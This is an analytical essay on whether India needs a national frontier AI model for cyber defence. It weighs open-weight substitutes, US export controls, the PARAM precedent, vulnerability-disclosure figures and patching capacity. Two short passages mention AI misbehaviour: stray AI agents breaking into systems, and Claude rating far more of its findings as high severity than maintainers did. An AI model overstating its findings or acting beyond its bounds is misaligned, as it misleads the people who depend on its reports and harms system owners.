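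Storing data in India does not by itself end dependence on foreign companies. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that a law can keep data inside a country while foreign companies still manage it and the system still relies on a foreign cloud or a foreign pre-trained model. For example, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India since 2018, but that rule alone wouldn't keep a foreign card network running if its owner suspended service. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, their cards kept working inside Russia because a national system had been processing domestic payments since 2015.

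### Two borderline cases

A Chinese open-weight model on an Indian server passes the main test of sovereignty, because nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch it off and the Indian agency decides what to do with it. India's control over its flaw-finding is less secure over time, because it can train the model further but relies on the Chinese developer for a much better successor. By Edler and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether foreign sources are politically trustworthy, India would still be in a weak position if all its open-weight models came from China.

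An Indian model on a foreign-owned cloud has the opposite problem, because an Indian company owns the weights and can improve them, but the cloud company can stop the service. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) calls the first kind of control legal and the second operational, and argues that ownership and compliance don't determine who can run a system. Indian jurisdiction over the data centre doesn't determine this either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) notes that a government's legal claim to a data centre gives it real control only if it can enforce the claim and the company cooperates.

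| Arrangement | Can an outsider stop it? | Who decides how it is used? | Can India improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos on hosted servers | Yes, within hours | Anthropic and the US government set limits | No |
| Chinese open-weight model on an Indian server | No | The Indian user | Yes, by further training |
| Indian model on a foreign-owned cloud | Yes | The Indian user, within the cloud's terms | Yes |
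| The same, with a tested copy on Indian machines | Only until the copy takes over | The Indian user | Yes |

The second case is much easier to fix, because an agency can copy an Indian model to a C-DAC machine and practise switching to it. If the developer of a Chinese model stopped publishing, these precautions would not give the agency a better Chinese model.

An agency can also lose sovereignty after gaining it. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, retraining and links to outside services can gradually introduce foreign dependence into a model that began without any. They think India risks building "sovereign inputs", such as chips and models, without the staff and procedures to control how the models behave later.

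### The argument for a national frontier model

Arun (2026), in *The Mythos Factor*, a column for The Core, makes the boldest case. He argued on 1 May that the United States already restricted advanced chips and could also restrict high-end AI tools or use them against other countries. He concludes that India needs the most advanced AI in a form that no foreign power can withhold. He doubts that private companies will build it, because the biggest Indian firms spend so little on research, so he wants the state to start the work.

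Six weeks later the US government did what he had said it could do. But it takes more than that prediction to get to his conclusion. As an argument about security, his case needs five premises:

1. Foreign access can be withdrawn.
2. Defending Indian systems requires capability near the frontier.
3. No substitute outside the supplier's control is good enough.
4. India can reach that capability while it still matters.
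5. The same money would not protect India better if it went on patching, auditors and evaluation.

The first premise is true, since the June export controls cut off every foreigner's access to two models within hours. Kapoor and Zutshi add that this can happen even when a company wants to keep its Indian customers, because it has to obey its own government. But the premise only justifies having some alternative, and a national frontier model is the most expensive one.

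### Does defence require the frontier?

Many attacks succeed without a model like Mythos. In November 2022, ransomware disabled the main systems of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, one of the country's most important hospitals, for about two weeks. The government told parliament that the hospital had not properly separated the parts of its network. The stray AI agents that CERT-In described in October 2026 also got in through ordinary weaknesses.

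The figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) support this view less than they seem to. The security company counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic by 9 November, of which attackers had exploited only two. But attackers exploit only a small share of all published flaws, and the purpose of finding a flaw early is to fix it before anyone can use it.

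The best evidence on the other side comes from Mozilla's testing of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 during that testing, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison isn't controlled, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But experts have examined Firefox for two decades, and a new model still found hundreds of flaws. An attacker with the better model would have had a large advantage over a defender with the older one.

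Firefox is a poor guide to most Indian software, though. Few people have searched the code of a state government's land-records portal for flaws, so even a modest model would probably find enough flaws to keep the portal's engineers busy for months. Anthropic says that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

For widely used foreign software, India mostly needs to install patches that someone else writes. The second premise is therefore true only of a fairly short list of Indian systems, such as the core of the payments network, telecom exchanges and grid control. The likely attackers of these systems include foreign states with their own strong models.

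### Are the substitutes good enough?

Open-weight models are the main substitute outside American control. They trail the leading closed models by several months on cyber tasks, and the gap is widest on the hardest tests. The third premise therefore probably holds for the hardest work on the best-defended systems, but not for routine searches of Indian code.

It also creates a problem for the fourth premise. If the best open-weight model is good enough, India doesn't need to build a frontier model. If it isn't, an Indian model would have to be clearly better than the best open-weight one to be worth the money, and no Indian model is yet close. South Korea, which has more money and stronger industrial laboratories, aims only to get near the best Chinese open models.

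Chinese developers could stop publishing weights, which would make a national model much more valuable. India would still have the last published versions, but they would become less useful as attackers' models improved. A sensible precaution is to keep a team that could train a large model if necessary, which costs far less than trying to stay at the frontier.

### Could India get there in time?

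Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take far more computing power than Sarvam or Soket has used so far. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), of the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, estimated before Mythos appeared that India could put together about $20 billion of public and private money over five years for AI, quantum computing and other new technologies combined. They put South Korea's plans for AI alone at $147 billion. These estimates are rough because they mix announced and actual spending, but the difference is too large for that to explain it.

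Time is a harder constraint than money. Suppose an Indian developer took two years to match the cyber model that was leading when it started. If the length of tasks the best models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the leading model would by then handle tasks about 34 times as long as the Indian model could (2^(24/4.7)). If the doubling takes eight months, it would handle tasks eight times as long. The trend may slow, but it would have to slow a great deal before matching a two-year-old model was worth the cost of building a frontier one.

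An Indian model two years behind the frontier could still find flaws in Indian code that nobody had searched. However, a foreign open-weight model of the same quality would probably be available by then, at no cost to India.

Fathom-R1, a 14-billion-parameter model from Mumbai, is a good argument for adapting open models, which is a different policy from building a frontier one. Supporters of an Indian model sometimes point to cheap successes like this, and Waslekar and colleagues cite Fathom-R1, which they say beat OpenAI and DeepSeek models at contest mathematics. Its developer, Fractal, made it by further training a Chinese open-weight model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason, and reported spending about $500 on that further training.

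### The Cray and PARAM precedent

According to a well-known story in Indian technology policy, Indian engineers built the PARAM supercomputer because the United States refused to sell India a Cray in the 1980s. The implied lesson is that foreign refusals make India more capable.

The refusal was only partial. India wanted a Cray X-MP/24, largely to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that it could help design nuclear weapons, and in 1987 they agreed to sell the less powerful X-MP/14 instead. That machine was running at the weather-forecasting centre in Delhi by 1989.

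The government founded C-DAC in 1988 and gave it three years and roughly Rs 30 crore to build an Indian supercomputer. C-DAC finished the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its engineers connected many cheap processors to work on parts of a problem at the same time, instead of copying Cray's fast and expensive processor. With its full 256 processors, the machine had a peak speed of about a billion operations a second, roughly four times that of Cray's X-MP/14. Real programs ran well below that peak, and programmers had to rewrite them for the new design.

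PARAM was a considerable achievement for the price. It gave India an institution, C-DAC, which sold a few of the machines abroad, trained a generation of engineers and still runs the country's flagship AI supercomputer. But PARAM did not replace the American machine for weather forecasting, the job India had wanted the Cray for. The weather centre kept using its Cray and later bought newer ones.

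The comparison with AI fails in three ways. PARAM used British processors, which were outside American control, whereas nearly all the chips for training a frontier model are American designs. Rs 30 crore would pay for only about 0.6% of a training run the size of Grok 4's. Finally, the supercomputers India was trying to match improved more slowly than AI models do. The fastest ones roughly doubled in speed each year, or eightfold over a three-year project. At the rate the British institute measured, the length of cyber task that AI models can do would grow about 200-fold in the same time. Speed and task length are different measures, but the gap between the two rates is very large.

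Kapoor and Zutshi make a similar point about India's nuclear programme, which also developed when the country couldn't count on foreign help. They argue that a nuclear programme provides a usable capability once it reaches a threshold, but the AI frontier keeps moving.

People also tend to remember the refusals of technology that ended well. In 1993 Russia, under American pressure, cancelled an agreement to transfer cryogenic rocket technology to India. India built its own cryogenic engine but did not fly one successfully until January 2014, and used engines bought from Russia in the meantime. India began developing the Kaveri jet engine in the 1980s for its Tejas fighter, which still flies with an American engine.

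PARAM succeeded because C-DAC combined parts anyone could buy in a way that suited the problem. The closest equivalent in AI security today is to search Indian code with open-weight models and good software built around them.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

The fifth premise is the weakest, because people check and patch flaws more slowly than models find them. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some open-source maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

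The company publishes running totals for open-source software on a web page. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures for reports and patches, copied from that page at the time. The November figures come from the page's last update (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
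| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

After seven months of Project Glasswing, maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws reported to them, or about one in eight. That share had doubled since May, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports are false alarms or duplicates, so the true backlog is smaller.

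VulnCheck gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of which came after early September. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even without replying to the report. The larger number better measures how many flaws are gone. Neither includes flaws that Glasswing members fixed in their own software, so both totals understate what the programme has achieved.

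VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be harsh, but its complaint about the burden on maintainers is fair. Anthropic has begun sending unchecked reports to projects that ask for them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. He confirmed 6 as minor vulnerabilities and rejected the other 19 because they described no vulnerability. KIberblick also mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

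Anthropic's customers have patched much faster. Anthropic says that in the three weeks after Claude Security came out, they used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as volunteer maintainers had patched by November using reports from Mythos and other Claude models. The company attributes the difference mainly to customers fixing their own code. The figure is Anthropic's and doesn't reflect how serious the flaws were. Still, it suggests that an engineer with authority to change the code can fix more flaws with a weaker model than an overworked volunteer can with a stronger one.

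India seems to have no national figure for how quickly its organisations install patches, but the known cases are discouraging. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in April 2014. Three years later, the Reserve Bank of India warned banks about cash machines still running it or other unsupported systems. In June 2018 the central bank complained of slow progress and set deadlines, the last in June 2019. Some cash machines may therefore have gone without normal security updates for five years.

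In March 2017 Microsoft patched the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware used two months later. WannaCry still infected computers at police offices in Andhra Pradesh and at West Bengal's state electricity company. A frontier model would not have helped in either case, because the flaw was already known.

One Grok 4-sized training run costs about Rs 5,250 crore. The same money would pay for two engineers, at Rs 40 lakh a year each, in each of 1,300 hospitals, utilities and public bodies for five years. India couldn't hire that many good engineers at once, and the thousandth pair would achieve less than the first. Some of the delay also has little to do with money. The Reserve Bank got banks to act by setting deadlines and threatening to take action against them, which cost the government almost nothing, while CERT-In's deadlines for fixing flaws are only recommendations.

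Supporters of a national model can reply that people don't learn to build AI by patching software, and that a frontier model would also serve the armed forces, scientists and businesses. That may be true, but these are arguments about military and industrial policy rather than about defending Indian software, and those wider benefits would have to justify most of the cost.

### Applications, specialised models and access

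Some Indian technologists never thought the country should compete at the frontier. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded Infosys and led the creation of the Aadhaar identity system, argued in 2024 that India should leave the giant models to American companies with billions to spend. He said India should use those models to build small models and applications that help ordinary Indians. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American AI company Perplexity, replied in January 2025 that India would be wrong to neglect the skill of training models.

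Nilekani's advice suits cybersecurity better than it might seem, because much depends on the software that chooses what to search and checks the results. After June, developers of Indian security tools should also make sure that their tools can change models, and should regularly demonstrate this.

The brokerage Bernstein disagrees with him about where the value lies. According to Business Today, it thinks AI moves profits from applications to the underlying models, so India can't repeat the success of its IT services companies with foreign technology. It compares advanced AI to a fighter jet that countries are increasingly unwilling to share. Bernstein recommends specialised models trained on private Indian data in fields such as finance, health, manufacturing and defence, rather than direct competition with the largest AI companies.

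The strongest case for India building its own model is for a specialised one. Indian banks have code and records of past flaws that no foreign developer can see, and a model trained on them could work better on Indian banking software than a larger general model. But developers usually make specialised models by adapting a general one. If they start with Qwen or GLM, India won't own the "intelligence layer" that Bernstein considers essential. This matters less for security than for profits, because the adapted copy keeps working whoever made the original.

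Researchers at the Takshashila Institution gave priority to access. They proposed that India bargain for Mythos and set up a task force, which it could start doing quickly with the people and powers it already had. Three weeks after they published the plan on 22 May, the export order showed the limits of relying on negotiated access. The order affected other parts of the plan less. The researchers suggested that the task force use Claude Security until it got Mythos, and the older models behind that product stayed available in June. They also wanted NCIIPC to monitor critical networks continuously instead of auditing them once a year or less. That would help against attackers who use previously unknown flaws, whichever model India has.

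### Institutions and the government's mixture

Waslekar and colleagues want India to build institutions before models. They proposed a unit within the National Security Council to watch for extreme AI threats, and a compulsory national security report on every AI model that India develops or imports. The unit is a good idea, but the reports would soon overwhelm it because developers publish thousands of models. It would do better to examine only those that run critical systems or have dangerous abilities.

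Kapoor and Zutshi call for an "AI continuity doctrine" but don't say what it would contain. A useful version could be short. The operator of each critical service would name the model it relies on, the fallback, the time needed to switch and the date it last tried switching. Srinivasan wants tested fallback systems for critical services by 2030, along with at least two credible Indian models. The fallbacks could be ready years earlier because they don't depend on the Indian models.

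Creating an institution can also be a way to put off harder decisions, and India's AI Safety Institute still did not formally exist 21 months after its announcement. An evaluation team protects nobody if operators ignore its findings. But it improves every other option, because without it the government can't tell whether using Mythos is worth disclosing its own code or whether an Indian model is getting better.

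The government is pursuing several options at once. It sought Mythos, used open-weight and Indian models while it waited, asked Sarvam and BharatGen for something comparable, and expanded the pool of chips. Palit and Kaur, of the National University of Singapore, defend this kind of mixture as a way to reduce dependence without copying the huge spending of the leading AI countries. Nobody knows whether Washington will cut off access again or whether Chinese companies will keep publishing weights, and a country that pursues several options on a small scale will be less exposed if one fails.

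Bernstein complains that the IndiaAI Mission spreads its money too thinly. That is a fair criticism of an attempt to reach the frontier, but a mixture can also be the right policy in the wrong proportions. Singh and Sengupta offer a way to think about the proportions. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing (C), models (M) and norms (N), and combine the scores into an index:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

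The weights w add up to 1 and reflect the government's priorities. Each score rises with spending, but each extra rupee adds less than the one before. The best budget is one in which the last rupee spent on each item raises the index by the same amount. If another rupee would raise the index more when spent on data than on chips, the government should move money from chips to data.

Their formula for models adds a term, θ·D·C, for the interaction between data (D) and computing (C), where θ is the strength of the effect. Because the term multiplies the two, plenty of one can't make up for a lack of the other. If India scored 0.6 on computing but only 0.1 on data for security work, such as private collections of flawed Indian programs, D·C would be 0.06. Raising computing to 1 would increase it to 0.10, while raising data to 0.3 would increase it to 0.18.

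Those scores are invented, and the index itself is flawed because it adds them up. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.2 on models and 0.8 on the other three measures gets 0.65, even if an outsider could stop its security work overnight by withdrawing the model. The index also leaves out patching.

It is still useful to ask where the last rupee would add most to security, and by that test the present budget looks wrong. The IndiaAI Mission allots far more to computing than to evaluation, though many of the chips reportedly sit idle. Another thousand chips would add little to India's security in the next year or two, while thirty evaluators could tell CERT-In which of its models work.
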